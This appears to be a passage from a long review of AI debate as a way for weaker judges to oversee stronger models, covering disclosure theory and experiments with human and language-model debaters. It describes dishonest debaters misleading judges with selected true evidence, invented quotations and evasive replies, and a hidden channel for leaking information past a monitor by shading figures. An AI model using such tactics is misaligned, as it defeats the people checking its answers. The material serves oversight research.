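Silence is harder to interpret when a party may have no evidence to produce. If there is a 50% chance that the company never received the total, the regulator's best estimate after silence is about 8.2, and the company will hide any total up to eight. A company whose drug cured nobody can then stay silent and get credit for about eight recoveries. Adding a rival who receives the total whenever the company does also solves this problem.

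Opposition is less reliable when rivals have different evidence and disclosing it is costly. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models senders who each receive a separate piece of evidence, or none. Adding a second sender doesn't change what the first discloses if disclosure is free, but if it is costly, each discloses less than it would alone, because it expects the other's evidence to move the decision-maker's belief towards the truth anyway. This loss can outweigh what the second sender contributes, leaving the decision-maker worse off than with one sender, even when the two want opposite things.

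AI debaters usually see the same material, and the main downside for them is using up a limited number of turns, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. It is still a reason to be cautious about rewarding brevity when debaters have access to different files.

### How little proof is enough

Often neither debater can prove the whole answer. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) finds that a judge needs "surprisingly little" proof, provided the speakers have conflicting preferences.

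Lipman (2002), in *Language and Economics*, gives an example in which a judge has to decide how much Bob owes Alice in damages. The right amount is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and Alice and Bob both know what it is. Alice wants a high figure and has no evidence. Bob wants a low one, and his evidence can rule out any single wrong amount but can't prove the right one.

Two messages from Bob can leave the judge with as many as 998 possible amounts. The judge does better to let Alice name an amount and then let Bob reply. If Bob rules out her amount, the judge awards 1, the worst result for her. Otherwise the judge awards the amount she named. Alice's best choice is the true amount, because it is the highest one that Bob can't refute. The judge learns more from one unsupported statement by Alice and one reply from Bob than from 500 pieces of evidence from Bob alone.

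Lipman and Seppi generalise this into a rule called "believe unless refuted". The judge accepts a claim until someone refutes it and makes another, and the verdict is the last claim, which no one has refuted. In the version Lipman describes, all debaters have the same evidence, each gets at least one turn, and for any two conclusions some debater prefers the first and another prefers the second. The judge doesn't need to know which debater prefers which conclusion.

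The rule also needs a burden of proof, because some false claims are impossible to refute. Suppose the clinic issues a certificate for each recovery and nothing for the other patients, and eight certificates exist. If Alice says that nine patients recovered, Bob can't produce a document proving there is no ninth certificate. So the judge must require anyone who claims a number to show that many certificates, and Alice can show only eight. If Bob shows seven and says that seven patients recovered, Alice refutes him by showing all eight.

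The theorem's main condition, refutability, applies to any two possible situations, one true and one falsely claimed. If some evidence available in the true situation would be unavailable in the false one, then some evidence must both meet the burden of proof for the truth and refute the false claim. When this condition holds, every equilibrium among the debaters leads the judge to the truth. Certificates meet the condition, as does a rule that lets each debater reveal any fixed number of facts from a longer list.

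With certificates like these, the judge should ask Alice for the certificate and rule against her if she has none. It would be a mistake to treat Bob's silence about patient 9 as agreement, as the judge does in the pixel game. To assign the burden of proof correctly, the judge has to know which answer would leave evidence and whether the debaters would have it.

Making debaters state a precise claim also reduces how much evidence the judge needs to see. If Alice and Bob may each show three records from the trial, she shows three patients who recovered and he shows three who did not, so the judge learns only that there were at least three of each. But if Alice has to name eleven patients who she says recovered, at least three of the names are wrong, because only eight patients recovered. Bob can win by showing the record of one patient she named wrongly.

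Lipman describes a small model by Glazer and Rubinstein that measures this advantage. Each of five facts favours one of two debaters, and the judge wants to know which debater has more facts in their favour. The debaters can show some of the facts that favour them but can't make any other claims. Even the best rule for interpreting what they show gives the wrong verdict in three of the 32 possible cases. The judge is right in all 32 if the first debater may also list the facts it says are in its favour, and loses when the second refutes any of them.

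These results apply to debaters with exactly opposed interests. Available proof also helps when debaters choose their own answers and both are tempted to repeat what the judge already believes, because either one can switch to the true answer, prove it with the record and win.

### Documents, code and signatures

Few disputed facts are as easy to produce as a pixel. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk given by Sam Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, at the time of Anthropic's Claude 2 model, describes a protocol that allows more ordinary evidence. Debaters must back up their factual claims, and the judge's final confidence determines their rewards. If the judge is 75% confident in one answer, the debater defending it gets a small reward and the opponent gets a small penalty.

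The judge can stay at 50% even if one debater argued much better, because a debater can argue well without making a complete case. Bowman accepts that many debates will end this way, as long as the judge's confident verdicts are right.

Debaters in this protocol must give evidence with each claim, whereas in the pixel game they give it only when challenged. The pixel game therefore requires much less evidence, but it can fail if both debaters believe the same falsehood, because neither will challenge it. When a member of his audience raised this problem, Bowman replied that the judge has to check that the evidence really comes from the stated source and that the arguments are sound, and that a successful case will often be close to a proof. That makes reliable debates long and expensive to run. He wanted to use them to check safety and to test other methods for getting truthful answers, not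 as a product for ordinary users.

A citation the judge has checked proves that a document contains certain words, but the words may be wrong. Lipman makes a similar point about a house deed. If forgery is possible, a deed proves only that the person has owned a house or that someone has forged a deed. It still rules out some possibilities, but fewer than a deed that could not be forged.

Code is easier to check because the judge can run it without trusting whoever wrote it. If the debaters disagree about what a program outputs, the judge can run it and settle the matter. But if Alice presents a simulation in which 60% of patients recover, running it confirms only what her assumptions imply, and the judge can't learn from it what happened to patient 9.

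A digital signature lets the judge check a record that comes from an untrustworthy debater. The clinic uses a secret key to compute a short code from the record. Anyone with the clinic's public key can check that the code matches the record, and the check fails if someone changes "did not recover" to "recovered". If the clinic signs each record separately, Bob can prove what is in patient 9's record without revealing the other nineteen. This works only as long as nobody can steal the key or break the signature scheme.

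A signature shows who issued a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the clinic wrote down the right outcome or that the record is current. If patient 9 seemed to recover and then relapsed, the clinic may have signed two reports. Alice can show the first, and it will pass every check. Bob needs the second, and the judge needs a rule that the latest report counts.

### Rewards settled later

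Some facts that nobody can prove during a debate come out afterwards, when a company publishes trial results or a court unseals a file. Developers could hold back part of the reward until then. Kartik and colleagues note that economists who assume senders can't lie often justify this by supposing a large penalty if someone later discovers a false report.

Concealment can also carry a penalty. In January 2015, the US highway safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over eleven years. In Kartik and colleagues' model, such penalties make the parties reveal more. Adding a second sender then increases disclosure further, whereas it reduces disclosure when disclosure itself is costly.

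The penalty has to be large if exposure is unlikely. Suppose a win is worth one point, a lie about patient 9 wins half the time, and the record has a 10% chance of later becoming public. Lying earns half a point on average before any penalty, so the penalty must exceed five points to make lying worse than conceding. If the chance of publication is 1%, the penalty must exceed 50 points.

Settling claims later also fixes the scoring rules for stated probabilities. If developers score only the claims whose truth later becomes known, and no longer use the judge's opinion as a substitute for the truth, Bob does best by stating the probabilities he believes.

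This works only if publication doesn't depend on the outcome. If clinics publish recoveries and withhold failures, a debater who always predicts recovery with certainty will get a perfect score. A trained system might also learn which facts are unlikely ever to become public, and lie about those.

A delayed penalty gives debaters a reason to be honest, but it gives the judge no new information during the debate. A debater who doesn't care about the penalty can still tell the same lie and win just as often. Proof that Bob can produce on the spot protects the judge even from that debater.

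### True evidence that misleads

Genuine evidence can support a false answer if a debater selects it carefully. Irving and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. Two players could see the digit, and one argued for the right answer while the other argued for a wrong one. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels, three chosen by each player. The players could choose pixels to fool the judge, but they could not fake them.

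The honest player defeated every wrong digit on 88.9% of the images. On the rest, at least one lie succeeded even though every pixel was genuine. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the rules allowed players to reveal only pixels with ink. An honest player therefore couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, the honest player's success rate fell to 74.4%, which also suggests that evidence is more useful when it tests a definite claim.

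In that game, the honest player had a reason to correct the false impression, but Holland and colleagues study impressions that neither debater has a reason to correct, because they don't affect who wins. Their example is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is with evidence she chose because it also subtly suggests that neglected maintenance is the cause. The judge reaches the right verdict and also forms a view about the cause, which nobody debated.

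Their model gives each debater two goals, which add up to

*U* = Φ + λΨ.

Here Φ is 1 if the debater wins and 0 otherwise, Ψ is the side goal, and λ is how much the debater cares about it. In the main results, Ψ is the number of bits the transcript reveals about a hidden variable *Q*, which is +1 or −1. For the bridge, +1 could mean that neglect caused the damage.

They apply this to the version of doubly-efficient debate in which the oracle's answers vary at random. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next entry in the transcript is 1, and a fair random draw sets the entry to 1 with that probability. An honest Alice estimates the probability from repeated samples. An Alice with a side goal adds Δ*Q* to her estimate, which shifts every figure slightly up or down.

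How much Alice can shade her figures without drawing an objection depends on *d*, which is about 150 times the sensitivity *K* of the computation. If Δ is less than 1/(16*d*), an honest Bob will almost never object, and Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the program outputs 1. Meanwhile, the information about *Q* grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where *T* is the number of steps, until it reaches a fixed share of the initial uncertainty. The proof assumes that the probabilities at each step lie between 1% and 99%. If Alice shades her figures by much more than 1/(16*d*), Bob objects and she loses.

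When *K* is 1, the limit on Δ is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, so Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. This channel therefore needs a very long transcript, whereas the choice of evidence about the bridge could influence the judge within a paragraph. The theorem is also about how much a transcript reveals, so it doesn't show that the judge comes to believe anything false. Holland and colleagues mention, but do not analyse, a variant in which the debater tries to move the judge towards a chosen belief.

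They propose letting Bob object to a persistent drift as well as to a single bad estimate. The judge compares Alice's figures with the oracle's over the last *W* steps and upholds the objection if the average gap is at least 1/(4*d*√*W*). An honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice who consistently misstates her figures by 1/(*d*√*W*) or more wins at most once in 150 debates. Catching a persistent error of 1/(16*d*) takes a window of 256 steps. Smaller errors need longer windows, which require more checking by the judge.

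Holland and colleagues say that this limits the strategy they studied but doesn't guarantee that a transcript reveals nothing else. For instance, Alice could shade her figures up on odd steps and down on even steps when *Q* is +1, and do the opposite when *Q* is −1. The average gap would then be close to zero, but anyone who knew the pattern could still read the hint.

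## Experiments in which the judge can trust quotations

Between 2018 and 2024, several research teams tested how well a judge does when only the debaters can see a picture or story. The rules guaranteed that any part of it the debaters showed the judge was real.

### Handwritten digits

The earliest of these experiments was the 2018 game with handwritten digits, in which the players could not fake the pixels they revealed. The judge, an image classifier, identified the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the two opposing players chose the six pixels. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%, so four pixels chosen by the players helped the judge far more than six random ones.

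Making the liar commit to a digit in advance mattered even more with four pixels than with six. Without that rule, the honest player won on only 59.7% of the images.

In this game, a search program rather than a trained system chose each pixel, after trying 10,000 continuations and using the judge to score them. The lies were therefore close to the best the rules allowed, which matters because the theorems guarantee that honesty wins against the best possible liar. In the later studies, the liars were people or language models that may have missed better lies, so a high score could be partly due to bad lying.

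### Certified quotations from short stories

Later teams replaced the picture with a text and took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages. On its hardest questions, most readers given 45 seconds with the passage chose a wrong answer, while readers with unlimited time chose the right one.

The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a passage to write one convincing argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both arguments did not help other people choose correctly. The same group then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

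In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) suggested one reason for these failures. The earlier judges could skim the passage for 90 seconds, and may have learned more from that than from the debaters. Michael and colleagues therefore hid the text from their judges. They used science-fiction stories, so that judges could not answer from general knowledge, and left out questions that a sentence or two of the story would settle. Most of the debaters were members of New York University's debating team.

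On each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations from the story. The software highlighted the quotations in yellow, so the judge knew they were word for word. Everything else a debater wrote could be false. The judge could ask questions and choose when to end the debate, but lost a few points for each extra round. On average, a debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

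Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies, in which a single person argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. No separate group judged without help, but judges stated their confidence before each debate began, and in 91% of debates it was within five percentage points of 50%. Michael and colleagues estimated that someone who had read the whole story would score about 92.5%.

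Consultants showed the judge more quoted text per round than the two debaters did together, yet the consultants' judges made more mistakes. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when an opponent fails to refute it, even if no quotation supports it. The one-pixel game relies on the same principle.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage of debate disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people did, and it was poor at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant was lying, but only 74% when it was honest. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. The GPT-4 results are therefore poor evidence of how judges would perform against an AI that was skilled at lying.

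### Language models as debaters and judges

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. Their main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 drafts of each argument and submitted the one that a second model rated most persuasive. A program marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the story exactly, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. Consultants had 300 words, so that judges read about the same amount in both conditions.

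*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used a similar check with language models as judges and three sets of questions about hidden articles. All but the weakest judge did better with a debate than with a consultant or with no help. But every judge did better still when it could read the article.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small version of Llama 3 to win debates against itself. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on verdicts from the two earlier studies of hidden stories. It saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

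The table gives the share of correct verdicts in the studies of hidden stories. A judge who guessed would be right half the time. The studies differed in their questions and rules, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | – |
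| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 76% | 54% | 48% |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Trained Llama 3 | Trained GPT-4-Turbo | 77% | 68% | – |

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a language model that could read the whole story scored 92.5%. Debate therefore closed about 60% of the gap between a judge with no help and a judge with the text.

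Making the debaters more persuasive made the verdicts more accurate. As Khan and colleagues' debaters got better at winning, they improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. Judges made more mistakes when consultants were more persuasive. Arnesen and colleagues found that training for debate raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training for consultancy made no difference. Their trained debaters quoted about twice as many words from the story as they had before training. The consultants quoted less, and in their second speech they mostly repeated quotations from the first.

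This suggests that when quotations are reliable and an opponent is present, a debater's easiest way to win is to find good evidence. But choosing the best of 16 drafts, or briefly training a small model, is a weak search for dishonest strategies. Earlier training had also encouraged honesty in all the models, which may have made them worse at lying.

### Genuine evidence on both sides

In a debate published by Arnesen and colleagues, the question is why a family in a story is travelling together. One debater says they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a character's plan to build a community there. The other says they want to make money, and quotes the grandfather boasting of a hundred million dollars. In the second round, each accuses the other of misreading the quotation. Neither debater disputes the words quoted, so the judge has to decide which quotation answers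 the question.

These second-round replies had little effect on the judge's accuracy, even though they look like the refutation that debate theory relies on. Arnesen and colleagues tested this by showing the judge two separate consultancies, one for each answer, each written without seeing the other's arguments. The judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for real debates. The judge was also as accurate after one-round debates, which allowed no replies, as after two-round debates.

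Khan and colleagues also found that extra rounds did not make language-model judges more accurate, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Judges in experiments with AI debaters therefore seem to have benefited mainly from seeing genuine evidence for both answers. Human debaters may have gained more from replying to each other, since judges rated them better than GPT-4 at answering opponents' points.

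None of these studies had the debaters narrow their dispute to a single leaf claim, as they do in the theorems. The judges read the entire exchange and formed an overall opinion. The high scores therefore support the looser idea that two opposed advocates with access to the same documents will bring out the important passages.

### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Michael et al. and Khan et al. each reviewed the human judges' mistakes. A mistake could have several causes, so the percentages for different causes overlap. Michael et al.'s percentages come from only about 25 mistakes in each condition, while Khan et al. examined 161 in total.

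In consultancies, the judge made mistakes mainly because they couldn't get the crucial passage out of a dishonest consultant. This contributed to 52% of the mistakes in the first study and 74% in the second. The dishonest consultants quoted real passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that contradicted it. When a consultant produced no contrary evidence, the judge could not tell whether the consultant was hiding some or none existed.

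An opponent who has read the same story solves this problem by quoting the missing passage. Debates went wrong mostly when the honest debater failed to do this. The honest debater's poor use of evidence contributed to 46% of the mistakes in debates in the first study and 67% in the second. Often they did not quote a sentence in the story that would have settled the question. Judges also overlooked clear arguments or evidence in 38% of the mistaken debates in the first study and 25% in the second. In the first study, a third of the mistakes involved a judge who stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their mind.

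Better debaters and more patient judges could avoid most of these errors. Michael and colleagues find this encouraging, but point out that more skilled debaters would also be better at lying.

Skill helps less when no short passage proves the right answer. In the study by Khan and colleagues, 26% of the debates that judges got wrong involved an answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and 14% involved one that the story only implied. The honest debater may then have to use a few sentences to show how a character behaves over many pages. The story still determines the answer, but the judge can't see enough of it, and so is in nearly the same position as a judge facing a hidden fact, even though every quotation is genuine.

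A judge's low confidence gives some warning of a mistake. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts in which the human judge was less than 75% confident, they kept 65% of the questions and the remaining verdicts were 94% accurate. Combining several judges' verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. High confidence was less reliable in the earlier study, where judges who were at least 95% confident after a debate between people were right only 88% of the time.

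### Gaps in knowledge and gaps in ability

Researchers wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems far more capable than themselves, but no such systems were available to test. So they hid the story from the judge, which gave the debaters extra information as a substitute for extra ability.

Kenton and colleagues argue that this is a poor substitute because future AI systems are likely to surpass people in reasoning, mathematics and creativity as well as in what they have read. A judge who hasn't read a story can understand any sentence quoted from it, but pointing to the decisive step of a proof may not help a judge who lacks the mathematical ability to understand it.

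A test of debate without a hidden text had weaker models judge a stronger one on questions about mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. Debate still beat consultancy. But of the two judges of middling ability, one did only slightly better with debate than when answering alone, and the other showed no significant difference. The weakest judge and a judge that was the same model as the debaters both did better alone.

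The mistakes also differed. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 wrong verdicts on a set of logic puzzles and found that 11 came from the judge's faulty reasoning. The honest debater had often identified the flaw, but the judge didn't use it. Of 12 wrong verdicts on a general-knowledge test, six involved ambiguous questions, and one involved a question that couldn't be decided without verified outside information. Experiments with hidden stories would rarely reveal that a judge can't follow a correct argument, because their judges seldom have to follow a difficult one.

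In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) accept this objection and say that every available way of imitating a more capable AI system has its own limits. They relied on the general abilities of Claude Opus 4.5, which played both debaters, instead of hiding a text from the judges. The judges were 507 people, divided across five versions of the experiment, and eight less capable language models. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read three rounds of argument, and then chose again.

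Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their confidence rose more than the debate readers' did. The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but accuracy started below chance, and with only 92 people, a final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of groups of three and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

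The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant, and the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues think debate may help most when it gives judges information they lack. Their AI judges' training data probably included the relevant facts, so debate gave most of them little new information. In the experiments with hidden stories, judges started near chance and had much more room to improve.

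A weakness of the alternative design, in which researchers hide nothing from the judge, is that an AI judge may already know the answer and may be almost as capable as the debaters. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the gap in ability was narrow for their stronger judges.

Their debaters also had no hidden source to quote, and the study describes no check on what they said. In one debate, the honest side said the supersonic airliner Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976. The other side said the United States could not have banned something that did not functionally exist. People were told not to look anything up, so those who had never heard of Concorde had to choose between two assertions. The low final score could be due to the lack of verified evidence, the difficulty of the questions or the skill of the debaters, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

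The objection about ability matters to whether debate can supervise a superhuman mathematician. It matters less for hidden facts, where the difference in information is the problem itself rather than a stand-in for another one. For hidden facts, the main limitation of the story experiments is the quotation check, because it lets the judge verify any passage a debater chooses to show.

### Debates without verified quotations

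Khan and colleagues tested how much their results depended on quotations by running debates and consultancies in three versions, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. In one version, the debaters could use quotations and arguments as usual, in another they could only argue, and in the third they could only quote.

Removing the quotations made the judge less accurate in both debate and consultancy, which Khan and colleagues attribute to lying becoming easier. The judge was more accurate with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, so the debaters' own words, which nobody verified, helped the liar more than the honest side. Kenton and colleagues think this suggests that the quotation check contributed more to the judge's success than the argument did, and they doubt that such a check would be available for supervising advanced AI systems.

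The comparison does not test forged evidence, because the debaters in the version without quotations could not present anything as the story's exact words. If they could have presented unchecked quotations, a liar might have invented a convincing passage, and the honest debater could only have said that it was false. The judge might then have been even less accurate than with no quotations, or might have learned to ignore them.

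The AI debaters did invent quotations. Khan and colleagues counted a quotation as fake if it was more than seven words long and had no overlap with the story's wording. GPT-4-Turbo produced fewer of these than Claude or GPT-3.5, and stronger debaters generally used more verified quotations. One would expect this when the software exposes every invented quotation and the judge is told to distrust them, so we can't infer whether strong debaters would quote honestly if nobody could catch them. AI judges still sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified.

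Khan and colleagues say their results apply only when debaters can provide verified evidence. Without it, they write, a dishonest debater could invent an alternative story in which the wrong answer is right. This is the two-world argument about patient 9 applied to fiction, except that the dishonest debater can also make up quotations.

So a score of 88% is good evidence that people can weigh genuine passages selected by two opponents. It can't be used to predict how often honesty would win if passages might be forged, because the software ruled out forgery before the debate began.

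A verified quotation is also unusually strong evidence in fiction. If the narrator states that the family left Earth to colonise a planet, that normally makes it true, because there is nothing beyond the text to check. A verified quotation from patient 9's record would prove only what the clinic wrote down. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to draw on trusted sources, experimental data or simulations, depending on the subject. They add that stronger models may know things that are hard to cite or to verify with any particular tool.

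## Experiments in which factual assertions go unchecked

Khan and colleagues warned that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. In April 2026, a researcher published a small trial in which debaters could do this. The judges knew nothing about the subject, saw no source text and, in one condition, could not check any claims. Yet the stronger of the two judges sided with the dishonest debater in only 1.9% of debates. The two-world proof about patient 9 shows that no protocol can guarantee such a low rate against the best possible liar, so the result needs explaining.

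### Three fictional worlds

The researcher had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three imaginary continents, with their governments, histories and unresolved problems. The trial used 106 questions about these continents, each of which required the debaters to combine several facts and left some room for interpretation. One question was whether a blockade strengthened or weakened the economy of a state called the Ossene Compact relative to its rival, the Taran Confederacy. The correct answer is that it strengthened the Compact. The blockade cut off the tin the Compact needed for bronze, so the Compact learned to smelt iron, and by the sixth year it was making more iron than it had previously made bronze. The Confederacy meanwhile lost 60% of its toll revenue.

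Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, argued for three rounds, one for the correct answer and one for a plausible wrong answer. Both could read the description. The trial ran three debates on each question, producing 318 transcripts. The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, and it saw only the transcript. Before ruling, it could ask a limited number of questions about the debaters' claims. Another copy of the 70B model, which had the description, answered them with "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

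The table gives the share of debates that the liar won.

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | – |

The last column covers only 39 transcripts. The small judge has no figure there because it ran out of room for text when it asked many questions.

Surprisingly, the 70B judge did worse when it could check one or two claims than when it could check none. The liar won 6 of the 318 debates when the judge had no checks, 28 when it had one and 30 when it had two. If the verdicts were independent, these gaps would be about four standard errors wide, far more than chance would normally produce. But each question has three transcripts, and the judge may tend to get them wrong together. Even in the extreme case where all three always get the same verdict,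 which leaves only 106 separate results, the gaps are a little over two standard errors, so the harm is probably real.

The other effects of checking are less certain. The 70B judge's increase with five checks is 2.3 standard errors if the verdicts are independent, but only 1.4 in the extreme case. For the 8B judge, only the increase with two checks stands out, and it likewise falls from 2.3 standard errors to 1.3. It is also unclear whether twenty checks helped. A judge that the liar fools 1.9% of the time would decide 39 independent debates without a mistake nearly half the time, and one fooled 5.3% of the time would do so about 12% of the time.

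The difference between the two judges is much clearer than any effect of checking. Without checks, the liar fooled the small judge about ten times as often as the large one. That gap is at least four standard errors, even in the extreme case.

### How checks misled the judges

The researcher read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks and wrongly with them. In about 60% of these cases for the 70B judge, the judge had asked about a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater and received the answer "no". For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a party had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text stated that the party had paid but did not mention any dispute. The model should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", and the judge took this as evidence against the honest side.

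About 80% of the 8B judge's new mistakes instead happened because it asked about a true but irrelevant claim the liar had made, received a "yes", and concluded that the liar had the better case.

Neither mistake could happen in the protocols behind the theorems, where the debaters narrow the dispute to one claim and the oracle's correct answer decides the debate. In this trial, the judge chose what to check from six long speeches after the debate had ended. The honest debater could not tell the judge which claim mattered, or point out afterwards that the "no" concerned only the words "without dispute". So the trial is evidence about what happens when a judge chooses badly what to check and a fallible model gives the answer. It doesn't show that a judge would do worse if the honest debater could choose the claim and the answer were reliable.

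### Why the liars lost

The liar in the two-world proof talks exactly as an honest debater would in a world where the opposite answer is true. In the one round of debate that the researcher printed, the liar did not do this. It argued that the blockade had weakened the Compact, but it accepted that iron output had overtaken bronze and called this misleading because the new technology had been expensive to develop. It also accepted that the Confederacy had lost toll revenue, but called the loss a temporary setback.

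In this round, at least, the judge had the two facts that best supported the correct answer, because the liar agreed that they were true. The debaters disagreed only about what those facts meant, and a capable model can assess that without having read about the continent.

A liar who followed the proof would have said that iron output never reached half the old level of bronze, and that toll revenue had risen by 60%. The honest debater could only have denied these claims. The rules allowed this, but nobody had trained the Llama models to win debates, and the researcher had chosen them partly because they were cheap to run. The question set also suggested an argument for each wrong answer. For the blockade, the suggested argument was that the Compact had lost its tin and had to develop an inferior substitute while the Confederacy kept control of the mountain passes. This argument slants real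 events rather than inventing new ones.

The judge may also have picked up clues unrelated to the facts. In the printed round, the honest debater cites a year and a percentage, while the liar gives no figures. A judge who preferred the more specific speaker would have chosen correctly, but a liar could have removed that clue by inventing figures. The trial has no condition in which the judge chose an answer before reading the debate, so nobody can tell how much of its accuracy came from the wording of the questions and answers. Under the two-world proof, a judge can still score well if it starts with a good guess.

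### A test with a better liar

A fairer test would use two versions of each world, identical except for the facts that decide the question. In one version iron overtakes bronze and the Confederacy loses revenue, and in the other neither happens. Each version would be the true one in half the debates. The honest debater would read the true version, and the liar would read the other and argue as if it were true. The judge's answer options would be just the words "strengthened" and "weakened", and it would choose one before and after the debate.

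The two-world proof implies that, without checks, the judge in this test will be right half the time on average. Any score clearly above 50% would mean that the experimenters had accidentally left the judge a clue.

A direct test would give the liar only the true version and train both debaters to win. The liar's win rate might start near the 1.9% of the fictional-worlds trial. If training raised it towards 50%, the liar would have learned to invent a rival record as convincing as the real one. If it stayed low after long training, liars would face some obstacle that the proof doesn't account for, perhaps the difficulty of inventing consistent details.

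The same design could measure how much a check helps the judge. Suppose the liar makes ten factual claims in a debate and only one is false. A judge who checks one at random, and tosses a coin if it is true, will side with the honest debater 55% of the time. If the honest debater can choose which claim the judge checks, one accurate check is enough to win every time. Reliably distinguishing 55% from 50% would take nearly 800 independent debates, but the effect of letting the honest debater choose would be obvious after a few dozen.

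### Physics questions that only a video could settle

People can be far better liars than the Llama models were. In the 2019 physics debates at OpenAI, Barnes and colleagues began with free-form exchanges, which did not work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. One trick was to break the problem down misleadingly and then make claims that were all individually true. The Llama liar attempted something similar with the blockade, but the human debaters did it well enough to worry the researchers.

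They also dodged questions. When an honest debater asked whether the water level would change if an iceberg had frozen unevenly, the opponent pretended not to understand, asked what "density varying" meant, and added a new question to take control of the discussion.

These liars succeeded even though the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that the judge could in principle work out. They searched the book *Thinking Physics* for short puzzles that judges often got wrong, that debaters could answer confidently, and that had one clearly correct answer. Debaters also had to be able to answer from an understanding of the problem and not merely from observation.

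The slinky question failed this last requirement, because a debater could only tell the judge, in the researchers' words, "I have empirical evidence". Excluding such questions removed the cases in which a skilled human liar could have misreported an observation.

The researchers aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. They gave up statistical comparisons to revise the rules faster, so they report no win rate to compare with the 1.9%.

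### Contested claims about COVID-19

Outside the laboratory, debaters usually cite sources that the judge has no time to read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied this situation with 121 statements about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. One statement was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

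The judges were 68 people in the United States. Half held mainstream views about the disease, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. Each judge gave an initial verdict and a confidence level, spent three rounds with either two debaters or a single consultant, and then answered again. GPT-4o played all the debaters and consultants, and the judges could ask them questions.

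For each statement, the researchers collected a pool of material that the debaters could cite. They ran web searches, kept the top 15 results, and had GPT-4o expand the short extracts to provide enough text to cite. The pools included academic papers and mainstream news as well as misinformation that supported the false side. Reliable sources were easy to find, but finding misinformation often required searching disreputable sites. The judges could not open any of this material, so they had to rely on the debaters' accounts of what a source contained. They could still recognise the name of a respected journal or notice that a source sounded dubious.

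Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. The study's breakdown implies that judges in consultancy gave the right answer about 84% of the time when the consultant was honest, but only 37% of the time when the consultant was dishonest. Judges who started with the right answer abandoned it about half the time after a dishonest consultant argued against it.

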